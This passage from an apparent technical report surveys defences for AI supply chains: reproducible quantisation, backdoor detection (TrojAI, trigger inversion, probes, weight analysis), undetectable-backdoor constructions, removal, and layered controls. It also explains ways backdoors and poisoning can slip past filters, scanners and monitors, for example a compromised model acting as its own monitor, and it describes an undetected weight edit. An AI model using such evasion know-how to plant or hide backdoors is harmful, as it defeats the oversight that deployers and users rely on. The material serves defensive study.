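One missing setting was the full recipe. A page may list only "Q4_K_M", the name of a common 4-bit format, even though the publisher has stored some parts of the model with more bits. For the smallest model, the researchers tried all 23 formats the publisher offered. They couldn't reproduce any of them from the format's name alone, but they reproduced all 23 once they had the recipe. The recipe was in the header of the finished file, so a determined outsider could get it without the publisher's help.

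The other missing setting controlled how the compiler handled certain calculations. The default already gave the right results on x86, but the researchers had to change the setting to reproduce the 4-bit files on arm64.

The file that failed on both machines was a 4-bit copy of a seven-billion-parameter model, made with an older release of llama.cpp. Its build is tailored to the exact processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations the researchers tried matched the publisher's. The two other failures on arm64 were trivial because the differing bytes all represented zero.

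The researchers compared only the stored weights, leaving out the descriptive data, where llama.cpp writes the location of a file on the user's computer. The seven-of-eight result covers only one careful publisher. A test on the same publisher's version of an IBM Granite model gave a similar result. The researchers did not try to rebuild files from the other repositories, so nobody knows what share of the 198 an outsider could reproduce by trying likely settings.

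### Why the build environment matters

The same program can give different weights on different computers because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds it to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. Many processors can also multiply and add in one operation and round only at the end, which gives 0.0088.

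Real processors keep many more digits, so the difference is normally tiny. But llama.cpp tries many possible scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can change which one it keeps, and many weights in the block may then be rounded differently.

The program gave the same output in all ten repetitions on any one machine, but its output differed between x86 and arm64 for three of the four formats tested. Telling the compiler not to combine multiplication and addition made the output match across the two architectures for all four formats. Quality did not measurably decline, as perplexity on a standard text was 10.750 instead of 10.744, well within the margin of error. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

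The calibration file was harder to reproduce. The researchers tried to recreate it from the same model and text, but none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched those in the published file. The differences were typically a few thousandths of one per cent, but quantising with the recreated file still changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file it used, not just instructions for making one.

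If an outsider does not know the build environment, a mismatch could be an honest difference or tampering. The study tested whether statistics could tell these apart. Honest differences usually moved weights by small amounts, while random tampering moved them further. But a check loose enough to accept all the honest copies in the tests could miss about two million altered weights in a model with 1.5 billion.

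An attacker who chose the weights carefully needed to change far fewer. By slightly changing the numbers that represent a single word, the researchers made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics detected the change. The attack worked on two of the three sentences they tried. A check that allows small differences, such as the per-layer tolerances in Sharif's proposal, could miss a change like this. An exact comparison would catch it, because altering any weight changes the hash.

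### Who does the rebuilding

Few users would repeat a quantisation themselves. The researchers propose that whoever makes a quantised copy sign a manifest of all the inputs, including the calibration file and the build environment. Independent volunteers would then rebuild the copy and publish signed results in a public log. A mismatch reported by one honest volunteer would be enough to expose a dishonest copy, if users paid attention to it.

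The necessary tools mostly exist. The program ggufpacker already packages quantisation inputs this way, and SLSA records have fields that could hold them. But none of the signing or provenance standards examined requires the calibration file or a description of the environment that would let someone else recreate it.

Checking a random sample might seem a cheaper alternative. Suppose a fraction f of a model's blocks is altered and a verifier checks k of them at random. The chance that all k are sound is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one altered block is

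P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

A 95% chance of detecting an alteration requires at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) random checks, where f is the fraction of blocks altered. That is 299 checks if 1% of the blocks are altered, and about 3 million if one block in a million is altered.

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so 3 million checks would cover 11% of them. To find a single altered block with 95% probability, the verifier would have to check 95% of the blocks. The formula allows for picking the same block twice, which makes little difference until the sample is a large part of the model. The attack on the word "hot" changed only one row of one table of weights, so a small sample would almost certainly have missed it.

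Sampling also saves less work than you would expect from the number of checks. To recalculate even one block, the verifier needs the matching part of the original weights and evidence that it is genuine. If the developer published only one hash for the whole original, the verifier has to download all of it, about 14 gigabytes for a model of this size. Rebuilding the entire copy is then simpler.

Re-derivation cannot detect a fault in the original weights, even one designed to appear only after rounding, because an honest volunteer who starts from the same weights will get exactly the same file. It also cannot detect a calibration file that an attacker designed to produce a harmful result, because a manifest only identifies which file the publisher used.

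### A complete record of poisoned training

Suppose the software firm's supplier adopts every control described here. It commits to a dataset of 4,000 agent traces, including 100 that a contractor has poisoned. It trains the agent in a protected environment, publishes a signed record and a proof of training, and signs the finished weights. Volunteers reproduce the 4-bit copy exactly. Every check passes, even though that much poison was enough to install a reliable backdoor in the online-shop experiment by Boisvert and colleagues.

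The supplier's training record would be complete and accurate, but it would not show that the contractor had poisoned the dataset. Once somebody discovered the poisoning, the supplier could use the dataset's hash to find the affected models.

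## What tests of the model itself can establish

If a supplier's training record doesn't reveal a contractor's poisoning, the supplier could still look for the backdoor in the finished agent. It could give the agent thousands of tasks, search for an input that makes the agent misbehave, or study the agent's weights and *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. It could also apply a treatment meant to destroy any backdoor without first checking whether one exists.

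| Method | What it assumes about the backdoor | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | The trigger turns up in the tests, and the tester recognises the bad behaviour | Permission to run the model |
| Trigger reconstruction | The trigger is short and consistent, or the response is always the same | Usually the weights, sometimes only output probabilities |
| Weight analysis | Planting the backdoor left an unusual pattern in the weights | The weights, and a clean reference model or many labelled examples |
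| Activation probes | The trigger changes the model's internal state in a recognisable way | The activations, and examples for training the probe |
| Removal without detection | Treatment destroys the backdoor before it destroys useful abilities | Usually the weights and some clean data |

### What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose an agent misbehaves on a share p of all tasks, and a tester gives it N tasks chosen independently at random. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

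(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tasks can be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves on no more than about 0.1% of tasks. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail about ten times a day.

The bound gets weaker if the tester misses some failures. If a grader detects only half of the insecure programs, the bound doubles to 6/N. Repeating the same 100 tasks 30 times doesn't count as 3,000 independent tests, because a backdoor may work often on a few requests and never on the rest.

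A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to tasks drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose a company's name triggers a backdoor half the time, and the name appears in one test task in a million. The tester would need about six million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. But inside that company nearly every task may contain the name, and the agent would misbehave on about half of them, even though the tester's bound was correct for the test tasks.

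Testers can improve their chances by choosing inputs deliberately, as CrowdStrike did when it changed only the supposed client in otherwise identical programming tasks, but they still have to guess what kind of trigger to look for. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding agent whose backdoor needs two conditions: signs of an American code base, and the name of a company or agency that does not appear in the developer's tests. If each condition occurred independently in one test task in a thousand, both would occur in one in a million.

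### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on more ambitious methods comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It addressed the case where an organisation has received a finished model from somebody else and cannot see how it was trained. Contracted research teams wrote programs to detect backdoors, and the US standards institute NIST tested the programs on models the teams had never seen.

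According to Reese and colleagues, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for these tests, about half of them with backdoors. They released some as examples and kept the rest on machines that cut off internet access while a team's submitted program ran. Each program had to estimate the probability that a given model contained a backdoor. The organisers gradually released fewer examples, and in some later rounds teams received only one clean model and one backdoored one.

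The models included image and text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors. Only 194 of them, about 1%, were large language models, and none had more than nine billion parameters.

The main measure was the *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 may still flag many clean models if its user sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly every backdoor.

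### Reconstructing a trigger

The most successful method in TrojAI was *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a suspected bad result to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, it works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a class that an attacker might want, such as "speed-limit sign".
2. Add a random patch to many ordinary pictures.
3. Calculate how to change the patch so that the model chooses that class more often, and repeat.
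4. Do the same for every other class, and look for a class that needs an unusually small patch.

If f is the model, t the chosen class and δ the patch, the program searches for the δ that minimises

average loss(f(x with δ), t) + λ · size(δ)

over the pictures x. The constant λ determines how strongly the search favours small patches.

The table gives the range of the best AUC in each round for which Reese and colleagues list a trigger-inversion result.

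| Models | Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text classifiers and other small language models | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detector | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifier | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on large language models came from only 12 test models. If six of those were clean, a detector that passed all six could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. (The shortcut 3/N is too rough for such a small N, so this figure uses the exact formula.)

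False alarms were a persistent problem because training also creates weaknesses when no attacker is involved. An image classifier trained on pictures in which cows mostly stand on grass may label anything on grass as a cow. The programme called such accidental shortcuts "natural Trojans", and trigger inversion can find them too. In object detectors, patches that exploited accidental weaknesses could succeed more than 50% of the time. Trigger inversion often recovered only an imperfect copy of a real trigger, and these copies succeeded 50–70% of the time, so success rates alone could not distinguish planted triggers from accidental weaknesses.

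Searching every possibility is also slow. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector, while the programme allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University, cut the time to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising classes and locations.

### Finding backdoors in language models

A program searching for a trigger in an image can adjust a pixel's colour slightly and see whether the result improves, but there is no text halfway between two words. The number of possible phrases is also enormous. The Purdue team avoided both problems with BAIT, which searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It relies on the fact that teaching a model a fixed response also makes each token of that response a strong cue for the next, even when the trigger is absent.

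BAIT starts the model's answers to a set of ordinary prompts with the same token, and repeats this for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the model then continues with the same text, with high confidence, whatever the prompt, that text is suspicious. BAIT needs the probabilities of the next tokens but not the weights, so a customer could use it on a hosted model that reveals those probabilities.

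BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods. The planted responses were short fixed texts, mostly 5 to 20 words long. There is no single response for BAIT to find in an agent that writes a different vulnerable program each time, or in a secretly loyal model that adapts its advice to the conversation.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner uses prompts that make the model repeat memorised text, then picks out fragments that might contain a trigger. It ranks these fragments by how they affect the model's output probabilities and attention layers.

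Users of the scanner do not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance, and the scanner runs the model without retraining it. Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate, but the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a model available only through a hosted service. It also works best when the trigger produces a predictable response. A backdoor that the model learned from many varied examples, without memorising any of them, would probably be harder to extract.

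### Analysing the weights

Weight analysis does not require guessing an input. In TrojAI, the teams calculated features of each model, such as the average and largest weight in each layer, and used them to train a classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. Some teams also used the *singular values* of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

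Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network does. Two equivalent networks may therefore store their weights in different orders. Some detectors sorted the weights first so that this arbitrary difference would not affect the classifier's output.

The method was fast, but its performance fell as models grew, because the backdoor's effect became tiny among the many other weights. Spare capacity also made backdoors harder to find. A large network that performs a simple task has many weights it barely needs, and a backdoor can use those without disturbing the rest.

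Testing a model for backdoors is much easier with a clean copy of the original model. If an attacker fine-tuned a public model to add a backdoor, an analyst can subtract the original weights and study only the difference. Reese and colleagues found this far easier than analysing a model trained from scratch, which has no original to compare against.

Even with a reference model, false alarms can make a detector useless. Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called Watch the Weights on agents with backdoors. It starts with the change that fine-tuning made:

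ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

The program finds the main directions of this change and measures how strongly the agent's activations align with them during normal work. It then flags any task whose measurements fall outside the normal range.

The detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in the online-shop and airline benchmark and 100% in the web-browsing one, so its alarms in the latter could not distinguish attacks from harmless tasks. The researchers blame the data used to define normal behaviour. For the first benchmark, most of that data came from general tool-use examples unlike the airline tasks in the test. But the web data came from the same simulated websites as the test, which suggests that even fairly similar data may not be enough.

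### Probes on internal activations

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b

and learns w and b from labelled examples. A high score might mean that the backdoor is active.

The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on language models whose triggers they already knew. A probe could have succeeded just by detecting an odd string, so the evaluators also put false triggers in the clean examples. The best layer gave an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted response had immediately followed the trigger during training, and 0.865 when it had appeared at a random later point. Performance often peaked at the fourth layer.

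These results show that the activations contain a signal, but an analyst with an unknown model has no triggered examples to learn it from. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a possible way round this. The researchers trained probes on general contrasts, such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. On the backdoored models from the earlier *Sleeper Agents* study, the probes distinguished prompts that would activate the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that the signal might result from how they had made those models.

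A probe of this kind also responds only when the trigger is present in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one before deployment.

### Unfamiliar models and weaker backdoors

A detector may learn the habits of the people who made its training examples instead of the general signs of a backdoor. To measure this, the TrojAI evaluators took detectors from three image rounds and ran each on the models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in the other two. Another team's later submissions worked better across rounds, though still imperfectly.

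In a wider analysis, the evaluators found that many detectors worked well on new architectures and source datasets. But these detectors were extremely sensitive to details that an outside customer may not know, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger.

The evaluators also tested the detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably. In a round on question answering, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. But in the tests on large language models, four detectors that had ranked the original 12 models perfectly gave widely varying results on models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The worst did about as well as guessing.

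Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data can weaken a backdoor without removing it, and the weakened backdoor may then be harder to detect. The evaluators did not directly test detection after fine-tuning.

Detectors that monitor agents' behavior have similar difficulty with unfamiliar models. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 records of agents performing tasks with six language models. Half of the records came from agents under attack. A program extracted 51 features from each record, such as how long each step took, which tools the agent used and how much data it produced. Sanna then trained classifiers to separate normal runs from compromised ones.

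The classifiers were right 92.7% of the time on the model that had supplied their training data, but only 49.2% of the time on other models. Since half of the records were normal, that is no better than chance. The order in which agents used tools was fairly stable across models, while timing varied greatly. Timing can depend on the provider's servers as well as on the model, which may explain part of the failure. When Sanna trained a classifier on data from all six models and included the model's identity as an input, accuracy rose to 90.6%.

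Even that result provides little evidence about backdoors in weights, because Sanna simulated the attacks by putting malicious examples in the agent's prompt or replacing its tools with compromised versions. The dataset also included only attack records that differed noticeably from normal behaviour on at least two features, which made the attacks easier to detect than a careful attacker's might be.

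An accuracy of 90.6% could also produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. Suppose the detector caught 90.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9.4% of normal runs. If one run in a thousand were malicious, a million runs would produce 906 correct alarms and about 93,900 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All these detectors depend on some trace that the attacker left. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls training can sometimes leave no trace that a tester could find in a feasible time. Its two main constructions protect the attacker against different kinds of tester.

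One construction uses a digital signature. Let h be an honestly trained classifier. The attacker releases a modified version, h′, that treats part of each input x as a message m and another part as a signature s:

h′(x) = the attacker's answer, if s is a valid signature of m

h′(x) = h(x), otherwise

The signature can go in details too small to matter, such as the last digits of the numbers in a loan application. Only the attacker has the secret key, so for anyone else, finding a triggered input is as hard as forging a signature. The proof covers essentially any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature. It assumes that secure signatures exist, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption.

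A tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which h′ differs from the honest model h, even with a copy of h for comparison. But a tester who can examine the inside of h′ might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, which first calculate a large number of random features of the input,

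φ_i(x) = cos(2π(w_i · x + b_i))

and then learn only how to combine them. An honest developer draws each list of numbers w_i from an ordinary bell-shaped distribution. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it, then trains the model honestly. An input shifted along the secret direction gets the attacker's answer.

Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, assuming that a different problem is hard.

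These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but both constructions require control over how the model is made, so they do not show that an attacker can plant one by adding 250 documents to a web crawl. The second construction also does not cover language models, whose developers train all the layers. The backdoors in BadNets and most of those in TrojAI came from ordinary poisoned training, and detectors found many of them. The theorems do rule out a backdoor test that works on every possible model.

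In the second construction, the attacker cheats only when choosing random numbers. A customer who could verify that the numbers came from an honest public source would block the attack, but no inspection of the finished model could.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a test may miss a backdoor, a customer could treat every downloaded model as if it had one. TrojAI began studying how to remove backdoors in its second phase, partly because discarding an expensive model is wasteful. In one method, called Selective Amnesia, a developer retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and any backdoor. The developer then reteaches it the normal task from a small set of correctly labeled examples.

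The programme scored removal by a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A treatment that cut attack success from 100% to 20% and preserved 95% of the model's accuracy would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a clean model, the score counts only the share of accuracy preserved.

One method worked very well on backdoored image classifiers. It compared the activations for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures and corrected any activations that looked wrong. The attack then succeeded on 7% of pictures containing the trigger, and the models classified 96% of clean pictures correctly. Pruning weights instead left attack success at 24% and clean accuracy at 71%.

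Language models were much harder to clean. The best entry on the published leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the planted behaviour still appeared in 66% of triggered tests on average. Even that fidelity score overstates the entry's success. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors, so a program that changed nothing would have scored 1 on each of the nine clean models and about 0.43 overall. The entry that suppressed the backdoors most still left the planted behaviour in 41% of triggered tests, and it reduced the models' score on a multiple-choice knowledge test to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

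Knowing the trigger helps a great deal in removing a backdoor. The Purdue team used its reconstructed triggers to cut the attack success rate in text classifiers from 98.7% to 5.8%. Reese and colleagues conclude that without knowing the trigger, nobody can be certain that a treatment has removed a backdoor completely.

Theory offers a stronger guarantee for some simple problems. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that a user can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer f(x) is a linear function, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any r. Instead of asking the model about x, the user picks r at random and calculates

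h′(x + r) − h′(r)

In arithmetic where numbers wrap around, as on a clock, x + r is just as random as r, so any trigger in x disappears from both questions. If the model is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2ε. With ε = 1%, the result is correct at least 98% of the time, and the user can repeat the process with new values of r and take the most common answer.

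The user needs no access to the weights and never learns whether there was a backdoor. The method works only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials and some other well-behaved functions. The guarantee does not extend to a coding agent, because a user cannot add a random number to a request for a computer program and subtract it from the reply.

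### What the tests need from the supply chain

Most of these methods need something other than the suspect model, and the results are only as reliable as those inputs.

Subtracting a reference model's weights from those of the model being tested shows how the two differ. If both contain the same backdoor, the subtraction removes it. A firm that compares its fine-tuned agent with the base model it downloaded can check its own training, but learns nothing about what the base model's developer put in the model. TrojAI largely excluded backdoors in a model's structure because a buyer can compare the structure with a published design. That comparison works only if the buyer has an authentic copy of the design.

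The data used for calibration or removal must be clean and must resemble the data the model handles in use. In the image experiment with 300 reference pictures, replacing five of them with poisoned ones raised the attack's success rate on one set of models from 17.8% to 25.7%. Knowing the original training data would help a tester choose suitable examples, and a record of the training settings would let the tester check whether a detector had been tried on similar models.

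The testing software must be sound too. Sanna explicitly excludes attackers who can modify the detector. A scanner has its own dependencies and often runs on the same machine as the model it examines. Somebody who controls that machine could make the scanner report a clean result. NIST worried that a submitted detector might attack its computers, so it ran each one in a separate virtual machine without network access.

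Finally, the model that passed the tests must be the one that people use, with the same quantisation, adapters and chat template. Hashes can confirm this for downloaded files, but customers of a hosted service have no files to compare and must rely on the provider to keep running the tested version.

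## How the two kinds of control depend on each other

Supply-chain controls help secure the data, software and reference models used to test a model. The controls also depend on those tests, because a signature or training record identifies a component but does not show whether it is trustworthy.

### What each control gives the other

If a model's page names its base model, a tester knows what to compare it with. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed a detector that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model. In nine setups with backdoored chat models, it flagged 93% to 100% of responses to the trigger and less than 1% of harmless ones. When the researchers used the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and near random for others. Having the base model does not guarantee reliable detection, however. When Boisvert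 and colleagues later tried the same method on agents, it flagged nearly every harmless task.

Provenance records also help testers decide what to examine. If a training record shows that one contractor supplied all the database exercises, testers can read those exercises first and write extra tests on database code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example, because hidden traits pass most easily between models built on the same base model.

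A tester can sometimes check the provenance record itself by examining the model. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, did this without access to the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the examples it trained on, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to keep that increase. Let S_m(τ) be the average log-probability that model m gives to the correct answers for task τ. The researchers calculated

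δ_τ(f → m) = S_m(τ) − S_f(τ)

for every pair of models f and m. If f is m's parent, the difference should be large for the one task that m was fine-tuned on and close to zero for the others. If f is m's child, the difference should be negative for the task f learned.

The researchers then found the family tree that best fitted all these differences. Across 25 trees of seven or nine models, they identified the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in the seven-model trees. The method assumes that the tester has every model in the family and knows all the possible training tasks, and it cannot handle merged models. It is wrong too often, about one time in four, to settle a legal dispute, but it could show that a label needs investigation.

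A firm with only supply-chain controls would accept the agent trained on 100 poisoned traces if its supplier had honestly recorded and signed that training. If the firm relied only on model tests, it might approve one model and run another. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers could not select the earlier version, so even without an attack, a test from the first month would have been a poor guide to the model's performance in the third.

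### How lineage changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose a scanner detects 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If a share π of all models is compromised, the chance that a flagged model is really compromised is

P = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

The table applies this to two groups of 100,000 models: models of unknown origin, of which one in 1,000 is compromised, and descendants of a model with a known backdoor, of which one in ten is compromised.

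| | Unknown origin | Known bad ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised models | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| Chance that a flagged model is compromised | 1.8% | 67% |
| Chance that a model that passed is compromised | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The scanner is equally accurate in both columns. Lineage makes the scanner's alarms useful by narrowing the search to models that are more likely to have the fault. It also makes a pass less reassuring. A descendant that passes is almost as likely to be compromised as a model of unknown origin that fails, so the firm should not clear the descendant based on one scan.

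These results depend on accurate lineage. If a quarter of the supposed descendants were mislabeled and were no riskier than other models, the 67% would fall to about 59%. The estimate that one descendant in ten is compromised also needs evidence, such as careful tests on a sample.

A second scanner could help when lineage is missing. If it had the same accuracy as the first and made its errors independently, two alarms would raise the probability for a model of unknown origin from 1.8% to about 24%, but the probability would stay at 1.8% if both scanners always made the same errors.

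### The case for several layers

*Defence in depth* means using several safeguards so that one can stop an attack that another misses. The usual argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every known control misses some attacks.
2. An attack succeeds only if every control misses it.
3. Whether one control misses an attack has no bearing on whether the others do.
4. The share of attacks that get through is therefore the product of the separate miss rates, which shrinks quickly as controls are added.

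For controls with miss rates m₁ to m_L, the conclusion is

P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_L

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses this formula for layers of network security. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always failed in the same cases, they would all fail together 10% of the time.

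The first premise is well supported. The second is true only if somebody acts on the alarms, and analysts can review only a limited number of them. Even then, a control has a miss rate of 100% for attacks it cannot detect, so it adds no protection against them. A signature check, for example, misses all data that was poisoned before it was signed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with invented detection rates for an assistant that reads documents. When the assistant is protected by the model's own refusals, an input filter and an output filter, 6% of harmful instructions typed by the user succeed. With the same three layers, 42% succeed when the instructions are inside a document, because the input filter examines only the user's message and hardly helps.

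*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) offers a proof that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. This follows almost directly from the word "confined". Data poisoning is not confined to one layer, because it starts in the data but can show up in the weights and in the finished model's behaviour, so different controls have some chance of catching it.

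The third premise is the weakest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in the failures.

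### What one shared failure does to the calculation

Suppose a firm checks its training data, scans the finished model and monitors the model in use, and each of these defences misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three.

Now suppose that in 5% of attacks the attacker controls something that all three layers rely on, and all three fail. This is a *common-cause failure*. To keep each layer's overall miss rate at 10%, suppose each one misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, independently of the others. The share of attacks that all three miss is then

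0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

That is 50 times the first answer. The firm could not find the difference by testing the layers separately, because each would miss 10% in both cases. It would have to run the same attacks against all three layers and count how many got past all of them. To be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%, it would need to run about 3,000 realistic attacks with no joint miss.

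Adding more layers that rely on the same thing would not bring the joint miss rate below 5%. *SAGE* (2026) proves that, in general, extra layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of the event they share. Even a poor control would help more if it were independent. One that missed half of all attacks, including half of those involving the shared failure, would cut the joint miss rate to about 2.5%. Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about AI safety research, where they would often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances.

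### Where common causes come from

One reason the two kinds of control depend on each other is that they can share software. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attack in early 2026 on LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI models. A compromised dependency in its build system let attackers publish a release that stole cloud credentials and login keys. The release's signatures were valid because the official build system had produced it. A build system may also export model checkpoints and package the scanner that tests them. An intruder could then alter a model, sign it and change the scanner so that it reports nothing.

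A single administrator may have the same power if one account can edit the data, replace the weights and approve the release. An attacker who steals that account does not need to defeat the controls one by one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve changes to datasets and new deployments, and that someone independently check that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. They acknowledge that many of these measures slow work down, which makes developers reluctant to adopt them.

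A poisoned model can also disable several layers of defence if a developer uses it for all of them. Suppose last year's model filters the training data for this year's model, scores its test results and monitors it after deployment. If last year's model has a backdoor that makes it treat anything containing a certain phrase as harmless, poisoned documents with that phrase will pass the filter, and the monitor will ignore the behaviour they cause. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that someone who controls a filter could let selected users or requests through while the filter otherwise appears to work normally.

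Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to check that a filter still catches them. This should show whether the filter has become worse in general, but it will probably miss a backdoor unless the samples contain its trigger.

Even a filter that no one has tampered with may protect less than its accuracy suggests. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to install a backdoor, an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of them would have to plant about 250,000. By Banerjee and Aarne's estimate, that would still be only 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. The 250,000 figure assumes that each document has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through. An attacker with a copy of the filter could find a wording that passes and reuse it, and might then need little more than 250 documents.

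One possible remedy, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for governments, is to buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. This reduces the risk that one compromised developer affects everything. But models from different companies often learn from the same web pages, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A second model is still a useful check, but a firm should measure how often the two fail together before it multiplies their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss a problem.

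### Three ways of dividing the work

Published frameworks cover many of the same controls but group them differently.

| Framework | How it divides the work | What it is most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Aarne | Infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing, and control of the model in use | Finding a kind of defence that is missing |
| RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* | Phases of a system's life, with specific controls matched to threats | Giving engineers a list of tasks |
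| Coalition for Secure AI | Data, model, application and infrastructure, for those who make models and those who use them | Finding who supplies each part, and which parts several controls share |

Banerjee and Aarne connect the two kinds of control most directly. They say auditing a model works better with access to its training data, and advise combining the two in most cases. They consider all four of their approaches underdeveloped and call for investment in each because no single approach gives complete protection. That is a good reason to use several, but it does not show that the four fail independently.

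RAND's guide is more specific. Its controls for the development phase include isolating the training environment, giving people only the access they need, staging attacks on the model and checking test datasets for tampering. Checking the datasets protects the tests themselves from a supply-chain attack. But some of the controls are weaker than they appear. For example, the guide recommends watching the training loss for signs of poisoning or backdoors, but the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used were such a tiny part of their largest model's training data that their effect on the average loss would be almost impossible to see.

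The Coalition for Secure AI treats filters and evaluation software as components with their own dependencies. This makes common causes of failure easier to find, because an inventory could show that the filter and the scanner come from the same supplier. A firm could reasonably use all three frameworks. It could start with the four approaches to check for gaps, then use the Coalition's inventory to look for shared dependencies and the RAND list to assign the work.

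### Limiting what a model can do

If a compromise gets past every earlier control, the damage still depends on what the model is allowed to do. Banerjee and Aarne's fourth approach, AI control, assumes that a deployed model may be compromised. It includes monitoring the model's actions, restricting it to narrow tasks and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can access.

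The limits have to be outside the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that merely ask a model to behave "Pretty Please" policies, and concludes that they do not reliably reduce risk. A model with a backdoor might follow such a rule perfectly until it encountered the trigger. Software that withholds a password from the model limits its access regardless of what the model tries to do.

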